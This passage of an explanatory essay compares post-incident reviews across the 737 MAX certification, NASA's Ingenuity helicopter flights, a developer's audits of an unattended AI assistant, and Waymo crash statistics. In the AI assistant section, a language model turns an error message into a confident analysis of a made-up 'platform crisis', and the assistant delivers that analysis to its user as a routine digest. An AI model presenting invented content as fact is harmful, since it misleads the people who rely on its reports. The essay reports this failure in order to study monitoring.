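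The FAA had also agreed in March 2016 to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know why a stabiliser was running away, because the procedure for stopping it was the same whatever the cause. This makes sense if the pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser, but not knowing about MCAS makes it harder to recognise one when the movement stops and starts again five seconds later while several other alarms are going off.

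### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

Under a system of delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of an airliner manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a new design on the agency's behalf. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well and spares it from hiring thousands of its own. The drawback is that those engineers review their employer's work.

After the second crash, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel published its findings as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), from the aviation news service AIN, reports the panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance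 Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the project, and that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority.

The panel also found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function", according to Reuters. Different documents covered different parts of it, so someone who read only about how far the stabiliser moved, or only about how a failed vane affected the cockpit displays, might not see that one broken vane would cause both problems at once.

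A more independent review would probably have helped, as Shneiderman argues is true of reviews in general. Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, told the House committee that the real value of certification is "a second set of eyes". But the faulty assumption about pilots was also in the FAA's guidance, so an independent inspector who followed it could have approved MCAS too.

The FAA's later conduct supports this. In early 2019, its office overseeing Boeing drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS and found no violation of the rules. The House committee saw this as evidence that the rules themselves were defective. Its report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, is openly hostile to both Boeing and the FAA, but its reasoning on this point is hard to fault. A compliance check does not test whether the standard is adequate, and this aircraft apparently met the standard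 and crashed twice.

A joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, had already identified this weakness in 2002. It found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots.

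### The estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. In it, the FAA warned crews that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, and instructed them to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the name. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after many of them had asked for information.

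On 15 November, a Boeing safety board classified the problem as an airplane safety issue. It judged that a false reading followed by the wrong crew response could lead to the loss of an aircraft more often than once in a billion flights. In practice, Boeing no longer treated the failure as merely major.

The FAA then estimated the risk with its standard method for aircraft already in service, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The National Academies, in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), give the basic formula:

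risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends badly × severity

Here, an occurrence was a false high reading that set off MCAS. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly, even after the directive, and that everyone on board would then die. For a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, it calculated 15.4 fatal accidents and about 2,920 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. That was 770 times its guideline for requiring action, which was 0.02 accidents. The House committee gives the lifetime as 30 years, while *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019) gives about 45.

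The FAA estimated 15.4 accidents on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would cope with a false activation, which means that it expected roughly 1,500 false activations. It was relying almost entirely on crews to keep those activations from causing accidents.

The FAA required a fix, which it expected Boeing to have by July 2019, and let the fleet keep flying in the meantime. The form for its review board, which met on 11 December, describes the risk during this period as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations".

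A rough calculation shows how that could follow from such a high lifetime figure. If each of 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 to 45 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 to 216,000 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July accumulate only 233. Their share of the 15.4 accidents is about 0.02 of an accident, or a 1 in 50 chance of a crash before the fix. The next table shows how both numbers change with the assumption about crews.

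| Crews that fail to respond properly | Expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime | Expected accidents before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1 |

The FAA had little evidence for the first row. By December 2018, investigators knew of two flights on which a false reading had set off MCAS, and one of them had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had received the directive, but the two flights gave no reason to expect a success rate of 99 per cent. The FAA apparently also lacked the result of Boeing's 2012 simulator session.

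Even if the chance of an accident was one in 50, the decision is debatable. At about 190 deaths per accident, I roughly estimate four expected deaths, while the FAA's guideline is no more than three in the period before a fix.

The FAA presumably used a more detailed fleet forecast, but a modest error in the assumption about crews would have been enough to exceed the guideline.

The National Academies found that the method usually produces a single number with no uncertainty range. It also has no threshold for grounding an aircraft, a decision that only the head of the FAA can make. The House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, then in charge of aviation safety at the FAA, said he was not familiar with its details. The analysts had found the danger and the review board had ordered a repair, but the procedure did not require anyone with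 the power to stop the flights to look at the estimate.

### The second crash and the explanations

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from the aircraft's left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the reading from the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this and then countered a second push. The recorded data suggest that the crew then used the cutout switches, as the directive required.

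By then the aircraft was out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data are consistent with the switches being on again about half a minute before impact. The captain's side still had the false reading. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

The directive gave pilots better information but did not change the aircraft. It therefore relied on much the same assumption as the original design, that pilots would identify the problem and deal with it before the forces became too great.

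Boeing defended that reliance on pilots at a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018. Its representatives denied that MCAS could fail through a single fault, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. Bahrami reasoned similarly when the committee's staff asked whether the single sensor and the other discoveries after the first crash had raised serious red flags for him. He said they had not, because the flight deck was designed to rely on pilots intervening.

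The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told the December 2019 hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known that a faulty vane had triggered MCAS. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner, for the article *'Clear from the beginning'*, that the unsafe condition had been obvious from the start and that such analyses often overstate the danger.

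Part of this defence has merit. Airliners rely on pilots to handle many failures, and Cox listed maintenance, pilot performance and the airline's own regulator among the causes of the Lion Air crash. But he rejected the idea that only crews from developing countries would struggle, because he knew of informal simulator tests in which European and North American pilots had let the aircraft get much too fast. Pilots also need to know about the function to act as a backup for it, but Boeing had counted them as a safety component while leaving the function out of their manual.

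### What the recertification changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In its summary of the recertification, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS over the stabiliser as the first three safety issues.

The new software compares the two vanes and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. This check would easily have caught the gaps of about 20 and 59 degrees on the two accident flights. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing also had to fix the alert for disagreeing vanes.

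The computer doesn't need to work out which vane is wrong, because the pilots can fly safely without MCAS. Schiaparelli had no such fallback.

The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, whereas Boeing had proposed in January 2019 that reading about MCAS would be enough. The new approval depends less on the crew reacting quickly, but it still relies on assumptions, including that the two vanes will not give similar false readings at the same time.

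## The Ingenuity Mars helicopter and a review after every flight

Engineers at JPL, which built NASA's 1.8-kilogram Mars helicopter Ingenuity, routinely reviewed the data from one flight before they planned the next. The Lion Air 737 MAX, by contrast, landed safely with a false sensor reading and took off again before anyone had studied its flight recorder. JPL had planned for no more than five Ingenuity flights, but the helicopter flew 72 times between April 2021 and January 2024. Through the reviews, the team traced a near-crash to its cause within hours. While the helicopter could still fly, they also found the problem that probably ended the mission later, but they decided to keep flying.

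### How the helicopter found its way

A radio signal takes five to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025). Ingenuity's flights usually lasted no more than two or three minutes, so a flight was over before anyone on Earth could know it had begun. Engineers therefore sent a detailed flight plan in advance, and the helicopter carried it out on its own.

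Like Schiaparelli, Ingenuity tracked its own motion by adding up IMU readings, and the errors in such a sum grow with time. A laser altimeter corrected the height 50 times a second, and a camera pointing straight down helped to correct the rest. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* what the software did with each of the 30 images that arrived every second:

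1. It read the image's time stamp to find out when the camera had taken it.
2. It predicted where rocks, sand ripples and other features from earlier images should appear at that moment.
3. It compared the prediction with the image and used the difference to correct its estimates.

In the last metre before landing, the software used only the IMU, because dust might interfere with the camera and altimeter.

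### The steps of an after-mission review

After a flight, Ingenuity stored its data and sent the files by radio to the rover Perseverance, which passed them on to Earth through an orbiter. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) used telemetry with 500 values a second for quantities such as altitude and ground speed. But the helicopter could send data only when the rover was within radio range. Flight 52 ended out of range, and the team waited 61 Martian days to find out whether the helicopter had landed safely.

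Once the engineers had the data, they compared the flight with the plan, and the readings from sensors, motors and controls with expected values and limits. Grip goes through the results of the first three flights in NASA's *What We’re Learning About Ingenuity’s Flight Control and Aerodynamic Performance*. These are some of them:

| Quantity | Measured | Expected value or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power spike at take-off, Flight 2 | 310 watts | batteries tolerate 510 |
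| Blade pitch in hover, lower rotor, Flight 1 | 9.2° | 9.9° expected |
| Blade pitch in hover, upper rotor, Flight 1 | 8.2° | 9.0° expected |
| Control input to hold position against wind | under 3° | limit of 10° |

The blade pitch did not match the prediction, which called for an explanation. The predicted values came from tests on Earth without wind, at a somewhat different combination of air density and rotor speed, and Grip judged the difference unsurprising. A reviewer who only checked limits would not have flagged it.

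Most of these reviews had to rely on the helicopter's own estimates of its movements. Grip reports that Ingenuity held its altitude in hover to within about a centimetre, according to its navigation system, but acknowledges that the team had little independent data to check this against. The stuck float in the supply truck caused the same problem. Outside evidence helped when it was available. On Flight 1, for example, the control inputs suggested wind from the east and south-east, which matched the measurements from the rover's weather station.

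The team ended each review by deciding whether to repeat the same kind of flight, change the commands, change the software or stay on the ground. Flight 9 was a 625-metre crossing of rough terrain, and the engineers knew that they had designed the navigation software for flat ground. They simulated the flight, slowed the helicopter down where it would dip into a crater, adjusted some navigation settings and chose a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. The flight succeeded, but NASA reported that Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre, only 3 metres inside the edge, a margin worth recording in the review.

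### Flight 6 and the wrong time stamps

On 22 May 2021 Ingenuity climbed to 10 metres and flew south-west at 4 metres per second. About 54 seconds into the flight, it lost one image from its stream of 30 navigation images a second. The gap alone would have mattered little, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp.

Suppose the timestamps were wrong by one frame, a thirtieth of a second. The helicopter covers 13 centimetres in that time. If it is also tilting at 20 degrees per second, its attitude changes by two-thirds of a degree. At a height of 10 metres, that moves the centre of the camera's view by about 12 centimetres. The software treats the mismatch as an error in its own estimates and wrongly adjusts them. The controls then tilt the helicopter to cancel a movement that isn't happening, and the tilting makes the next mismatch bigger.

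Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed within about five metres of its target. Grip largely credits the stability margin, the amount of error or delay that a control system can absorb before its corrections do more harm than good. A slightly late correction still pushes against the swing, but if it comes half a cycle late, it pushes the craft the way it is already going and the swings grow. JPL had left a wide margin, including for errors in timing, and no earlier flight had needed all of it.

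A rule for landing also helped, partly by luck. As on every flight, the software stopped using the camera in the final metre, so it no longer received the bad corrections. The helicopter levelled out and touched down at its normal speed. The engineers had chosen this rule because of dust and to get a smooth estimate of the descent, not to protect against wrong time stamps.

The data reached Earth a few hours later. In NASA's *Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flight* (2022), Grip recalls that the team diagnosed the problem within another couple of hours. It took longer to explain why the image had gone missing. NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) gives the team's hypothesis that taking 13-megapixel colour pictures with a second camera overloaded the processor, which then occasionally dropped a navigation image. The team therefore took no colour pictures on Flights 7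 and 8 while it prepared a software update to detect and correct mismatched time stamps. The update was a better remedy than leaving the colour camera off because it did not depend on the hypothesis being right.

A design review might well have found the fault if engineers had deleted one image from a simulated flight and then checked the time stamps, which is ordinary fault injection. JPL had considered failures in other parts. Before Ingenuity reached Mars, the team had asked what it would do if the inclinometer, a tilt sensor used before take-off, did not work there. When the sensor failed in 2022, a software update that used the accelerometers instead was on its way to Mars within days.

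### When the fix ran out

The update worked for two years. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) credits the update with 46 flights, though that number apparently includes Flights 7 and 8, which came before it. On Flight 53, in July 2023, the camera system dropped more images than the update allowed for. A contingency program called LAND_NOW landed the helicopter 74 seconds into a planned 136-second flight. Travis Brown, by then the chief engineer, writes in NASA's *The Long Wait* that nobody had seen the synchronisation fail in this way on 52 flights or in years of ground tests. The team strongly suspected a cause but had not proved it. The earlier flights had shown that the update could handle the dropouts that occurred on them, but they provided very little evidence about larger ones.

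Brown also describes a more dangerous fault, which the team found just in time. A software update in October 2022 had let Ingenuity shift its landing spot away from ground that looked hazardous, including during emergency landings. One month before Flight 53, engineers discovered that this shifting could interact with the emergency landing function in a "potentially fatal" way, and they turned it off for emergencies. A review of flight records could not have revealed the fault, because Ingenuity had not yet made an emergency landing on Mars.

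### The last flight

By January 2024 the helicopter had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. On 18 January it took off on Flight 72, a short vertical hop to check its systems and photograph the surroundings. It climbed to 12 metres, began to descend after 19 seconds and was back on the ground by 32 seconds, when communications stopped. Contact resumed the next day. Pictures received six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

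JPL investigated together with AeroVironment, a company that had helped to design the helicopter, so the inquiry lacked the independence of an NTSB investigation. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) sets out the sequence that the engineers consider most likely:

- About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track.
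- Its errors let the helicopter reach the ground with a high sideways speed.
- The helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple, and the impact made it pitch and roll abruptly.
- The spinning blades could not take the sudden load, and all four broke about a third of the way from the tip.
- The damaged rotor shook so violently that one blade came off at its root, and the resulting demand for power cut off communications.

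The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Telemetry recorded the loss of visible features. The engineers inferred the sideways speed from photographs, which showed that the helicopter had bounced and ploughed through the sand. Their evidence on the blades was pictures of the damage and a structural analysis. Scientific American reported soon after the flight that they thought the rotor had struck the ground. They later dropped that explanation because, Grip told SpaceNews, all four blades had similar damage at the same weak point, which suggests that similar bending loads broke them.

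Grip also said that the team could not reconstruct the details around the moment of landing. The blades may have weakened through wear, or suffered unnoticed damage on the previous flight, and broken just before touchdown. JPL considers several scenarios viable. Future navigation systems need a fix for the loss of tracking in any case, but the right remedy for future rotors depends on whether the blades failed from accumulated damage or in one hard landing. The inquiry's recommendations include handling telemetry more robustly when something goes wrong.

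### Whether the earlier flights gave a warning

The team saw signs of trouble in the logs of Flights 70 and 71. Teddy Tzanetos, the project manager, says in NASA's *Ingenuity's Final Flight* (2024) that the logs showed the number of tracked features falling. Brown told SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though it remained within the range of past experience. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what JPL had designed the helicopter for, but the helicopter appeared undamaged.

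The trend seen in Flight 70 was a warning, and Flight 71 exceeded a limit by a wide margin. Tzanetos explains that the team had to go north-west because the river led that way. The team adjusted settings where it could and tried to learn as much as possible. NASA had classed Ingenuity as a high-risk, low-budget experiment whose loss it could accept, and by then the helicopter had made 66 more flights than planned. Flying on was reasonable under those terms, though an airline with the same flight records should have grounded the aircraft.

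The review might still have led the team to plan a lower hop for Flight 72. If the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, it counts part of Martian gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 metres per second squared. Without help from the camera, the error in speed reaches 0.8 metres per second after a 12-second descent, above the design limit of 0.5. After a three-second descent from a lower hop, it would be only 0.2. This is a rough calculation made with hindsight, and a lower hop would have shown less of the surroundings, which the team needed to see to locate the helicopter.

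### What airlines look for in their flight data

Airlines run a similar review on a much larger scale, called flight-data monitoring. They regularly copy the recorded data from their aircraft, and software checks every flight for values beyond set limits, such as too fast a descent close to the runway or too steep a bank near the ground. Analysts examine the serious cases and count the milder ones. An aircraft that lands much too fast on a long, dry runway will stop without trouble, and its crew may think no more about it, but the software flags the landing. If such landings become more common at one airport over several months, the airline can change its training or its approach procedure before a crew lands too fast on a short, wet runway. The trend can be informative even when no single flight breaks a limit, as on Ingenuity's Flight 70.

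This method finds only what somebody has thought to measure and set a limit for. A limit on tilt would have flagged Flight 6, but it would have pointed to the swinging and not to the time stamps. No limit would have flagged the clash between Ingenuity's two landing functions, which left no trace in any flight's data. Automatic audits that check software agents' logs against a list of rules have the same weakness. Software can also search for unusual flights without a preset limit, but an analyst then has to work out whether each oddity is dangerous or merely rare. Speed also matters, because a programme that processed its data every few days would have flagged the Lion Air aircraft's false reading only after the crash.

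## An unattended AI assistant and what its daily audits missed

Wei Wu, a software developer, built a routine review for a personal AI assistant, similar to the reviews airlines do of their flights, and then counted what the review missed. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs unattended. It collected research papers, looked for connections among saved notes every night, and sent the results by WhatsApp and Discord. Large language models, which are programs that generate text, wrote most of what it sent.

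Wu published the study in June 2026. By then the system had 4,286 unit tests, which run pieces of code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. It also had 827 audit checks, each of which tests a condition that should hold across the whole system. Wu documented 22 failures over eight weeks, and all the tests and checks were passing during most of them.

### What the audit compared

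The audit began with a message that came at the wrong time. At 4 a.m. on 7 April 2026, Wu received a digest of papers that was due at 8. The system's 610 unit tests at that point all passed. As Wu explains in *Why Enterprise AI Needs Ontology Before It Needs More Models*, the file that listed the jobs had the new times, but the computer's scheduler was still using the old ones. Wu looked for other differences between what the system was supposed to do and what it did, and found many:

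| Declared | Actual | Undetected for |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the model at most 12 tools, such as a search function | 18 tools with every request | weeks |
| Collect papers at 08:00 and 20:00 | every three hours | days |
| Post every notification to Discord | six channel addresses were blank, so the posts vanished | unknown |
| Security score of 98 out of 100 | weeks old, with no automatic update | weeks |

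The existing checks had confirmed that a job was in the schedule, but not that its time was right.

Wu therefore wrote a list of invariants, statements that must always hold, with code to test each one. To test the tool limit, for example, the code passes every permitted tool through the program that trims the tool list and counts how many remain. This audit ran daily at 07:00. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) reports that in early May all 36 declared jobs were in the scheduler, but only 11 of 14 declared sources were in the search index. The audit could evidently find the kinds of faults Wu had built it to find.

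The shallowest checks look for a setting in the files, the next test whether it works where the program runs, and the deepest look for the intended result. In April, notifications about papers failed for three days although the files passed every check. The scheduler was starting three jobs without loading their settings, so the messages went to a placeholder phone number.

### Failures that nobody noticed

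Wu counted a failure as silent if it lasted for some time while the automatic indicators stayed green. A few borderline cases did raise an alert, but nobody could tell from it what was wrong. Wu reported that the silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, but also mentioned a nine-hour outage.

The 13-hour silence started when the assistant finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the surrounding software reserved for a control file. Once the file had something in it, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code word before sending the reply, so every message to the assistant got an empty answer.

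The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. The operating system, macOS, was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. It also blocked Wu's investigation tools, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis program recorded the empty results as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did. The 70 per cent figure partly reflects the definition of a silent failure, because a failure that keeps the automatic indicators green can be found in few other ways. Wu also concedes that this operator may have been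 unusually attentive.

The field report *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) gives a similar share for a second small operation, a Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen specialised AI workers. Its owners had AI search roughly 4,000 recorded conversations for mistakes that someone or something had caught. A human had caught 57 to 63 per cent of those mistakes. Both operations depended heavily on a person who knew what the output should look like.

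### How an error message became a news analysis

One failure involved the nightly job that looks for connections among about 290 notes. In the first stage, a model extracts the interesting points from the notes, and in the second, a model looks for patterns across those points.

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The program that was writing the request to the model crashed on that character and sent only part of the request.
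3. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The first stage wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its results, so the second stage received the error messages as if they were points from the notes.
5. The second model, which had instructions to find patterns, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models, and the model had invented the crisis.
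6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

An ordinary program would probably have stopped or printed gibberish at the fifth step. The language model instead turned the error into readable prose, a kind of failure Wu calls "fail-plausible". The audit could have confirmed that the job was scheduled, had run and had sent a message. To catch the failure, it would have had to check the content passing between the stages, for example by searching the extracted points for error codes.

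The most important of Wu's four kinds of change was a single redirection symbol that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu argues that repairing only the malformed character would have been cosmetic, since something else would eventually cause another error.

Experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) suggest that telling a model to be careful with suspicious data works badly. The agents received tool results that were wrong but looked normal, such as a false count of the samples in a catalogue. Without protection, they answered wrongly 74 per cent of the time. In runs where a consistency check added a plain warning that the result had failed, they still reported the bad number 64 per cent of the time. The outcome depended much less on the model when the software running the tools decided what to do with a failed result.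 Wu likewise treats instructions to the model as the last line of defence.

### Whether the audit could predict anything

Midway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and judged what the audit could have done about each.

| Judgement | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The audit, as it stood beforehand, would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| The audit would have given partial warning | 2 |
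| The audit missed it because no check covered that kind of problem | 12 |
| Checks added afterwards would block a repeat | 13 |

Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from coming back but do not predict new ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, restates this conclusion as the stronger claim that audits "cannot predict failures".

The audit's score of zero follows partly from how Wu chose the incidents. A failure entered the collection only if the automatic indicators had stayed green, and the audit was one of those indicators. If the audit had reported 85 of 100 new faults the next morning, only the other 15 would have become silent incidents, and the audit would have scored zero on those. An audit that reported nothing would have got the same score. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, which also caught almost none of the incidents,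 but does not apply it to the audit.

Fifteen incidents would be a small sample even without this problem. An audit that could prevent 18 per cent of new failures would still miss 15 in a row about one time in twenty. The audit also grew during the study, from 36 checks on 9 April to 827 at the end, so the look-back does not measure how well the final set of checks would have done.

The calligraphy business made the same mistake and corrected it. Its report originally stressed that written rules telling the AI to check for earlier work had caught none of 19 cases in which the team redid something it had already settled. According to a later correction, the owners had found those cases by searching for messages in which a person corrected the AI. When a rule worked, nobody had anything to correct, so the search could not have found cases where a rule had worked.

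Measuring prediction properly requires counting the successes too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closer, because it started with 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent systems on security tasks, then looked for silent failures and confirmed 170, about one run in six. An operator could test an audit like Wu's by freezing the list of checks for a few months and recording every new fault, including those the audit reports first.

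The count of 13 repeats that the new checks would block is also Wu's judgement, made by a more lenient standard. Wu counted prevention only if it would have been complete, but counted a repeat as blocked even if a check would only partly block it. But Wu has other evidence that such checks help. Two days after Wu repaired a script that was missing a line, an automated tool made the same error in eight scripts. Wu then began turning such lessons into programs that search all the code for a type of error, and reports that no error covered by one of these programs has returned. That record covers only a few weeks, though the missing-line error had returned after two days.

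Whether a failure counts as a repeat or as new also depends on how broad the check is. In April, Wu added a job to the list of jobs but forgot to put it in the scheduler. The job missed two nightly runs before the user noticed. The audit now compares the whole list with the scheduler, so it should catch any forgotten job, including jobs added later. A separate search of the scripts found 51 places where a notification could fail without leaving any record. Identifying these possible failures was a modest kind of prediction.

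Wu's audit was limited because most of it came from past problems. The description of *openclaw-ontology-engine*, the version Wu released for others to use, states that "every rule in this engine exists because a real production incident demanded it". Such a list will be best at preventing repeats. HAZOP, which Hawkins and colleagues recommend for autonomous systems, starts from the ways a design could fail. Wu did not try it, but it might have suggested some of the missing checks.

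The 12 is probably the most useful number in the look back. It suggests that most of the missed failures were of kinds nobody had thought to check for, so running the same checks more often, or adding similar ones, would have made little difference. The study covers only one system, however, and Wu classified the incidents with the AI model that had helped build the system and write the study. No outsider has repeated the classification, though Wu has published all 22 incident reports, which makes that possible. By contrast, outsiders did examine OpenAI's agents after a real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

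### Breaking the system to test its checks

If a check never reports a failure, the system may be healthy or the check may be broken. To find out whether the check works, Wu breaks what it is supposed to protect, runs the audit, confirms that the check reports a failure, and then undoes the damage. This is fault injection, as in the sensor tests that could have saved Schiaparelli, but Wu uses it to test the check itself.

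One of these tests exposed a serious fault in the audit. Wu had written a new check and deliberately broken the system to trigger it, but the check passed. The program that ran the audit looked for each check's code under one label, and the code for this check was under another. The program found nothing, ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass. For months, 67 checks had been running empty in this way, equal to about 8 per cent of the final total.

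An earlier fault had the same effect. The summary counted only the checks that reported a failure, so when a check crashed before finishing, it was left out and the audit reported that everything was in order.

Researchers who test AI agents have found similar problems in their own software. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes how a mistyped server name could have silently removed a check and turned an agent's failure into a pass. The researchers looked through all 76 of their checks, found none affected, and made the software refuse to run with such a mismatch. They also made it count the available tools before each run, because an agent that received no tools by accident would otherwise seem to have stalled on its own.

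Wu also ran a larger exercise with 16 deliberate failures, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The audit did not catch them all the first time, but it caught all 16 after Wu added more checks. This is good evidence that those alarms work, but little evidence of whether the audit would catch other kinds of failure.

Adding checks can also cause problems. In May Wu let the audit repair the scheduler whenever a job was missing. Because a job's name differed between the two lists, the audit added duplicate entries on three occasions. Wu now requires the audit to report problems without changing anything.

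## Waymo's crash record and how much safety it can prove

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Every few months it compares the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers. This is a routine review of a whole fleet's results. Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles to learn from, compared with the 22 failures Wu had, and that is enough to support a claim with numbers. Its record is strong evidence about injuries, much weaker evidence about deaths, and weaker still about any single release of the software.

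### The comparison up to June 2026

Waymo (2026) published its latest figures on 24 September. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo's public safety hub gives the results as rates and differences, and the counts below are calculated from these. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

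| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo draws its intervals as error bars on a chart. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. They treat the human rate as exactly known. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be only 15 per cent of the number human drivers would have had.

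Serious crashes in a single city can be too few to interpret. The hub shows a 100 per cent reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because Waymo had no such crash in any of them. Over the same mileage, human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so the zero there is informative. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of no serious crash.

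Waymo also sorts the crashes by type. These are the main types among crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

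Rear-end crashes fell least, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little to prevent the driver behind from hitting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. The review used a wider definition of "serious" than the hub's.

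### How Waymo matched the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use and left out freeways, where the taxis had driven too few miles for a comparison.

They then weighted each small area within a county by the miles Waymo drove there. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.4, more than twice as high. The real benchmarks also differ greatly by place. For injury crashes, the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

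Two other adjustments to the human benchmark are easy to get wrong. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it has to compare them with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, using crashes per mile would nearly halve the human rate. Waymo also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the benchmark accordingly. This correction is uncertain and may differ from city to city, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo made no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury.

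Waymo could not adjust for time of day, because the annual mileage estimates don't include it, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. That makes it the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

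### What outsiders found and disputed

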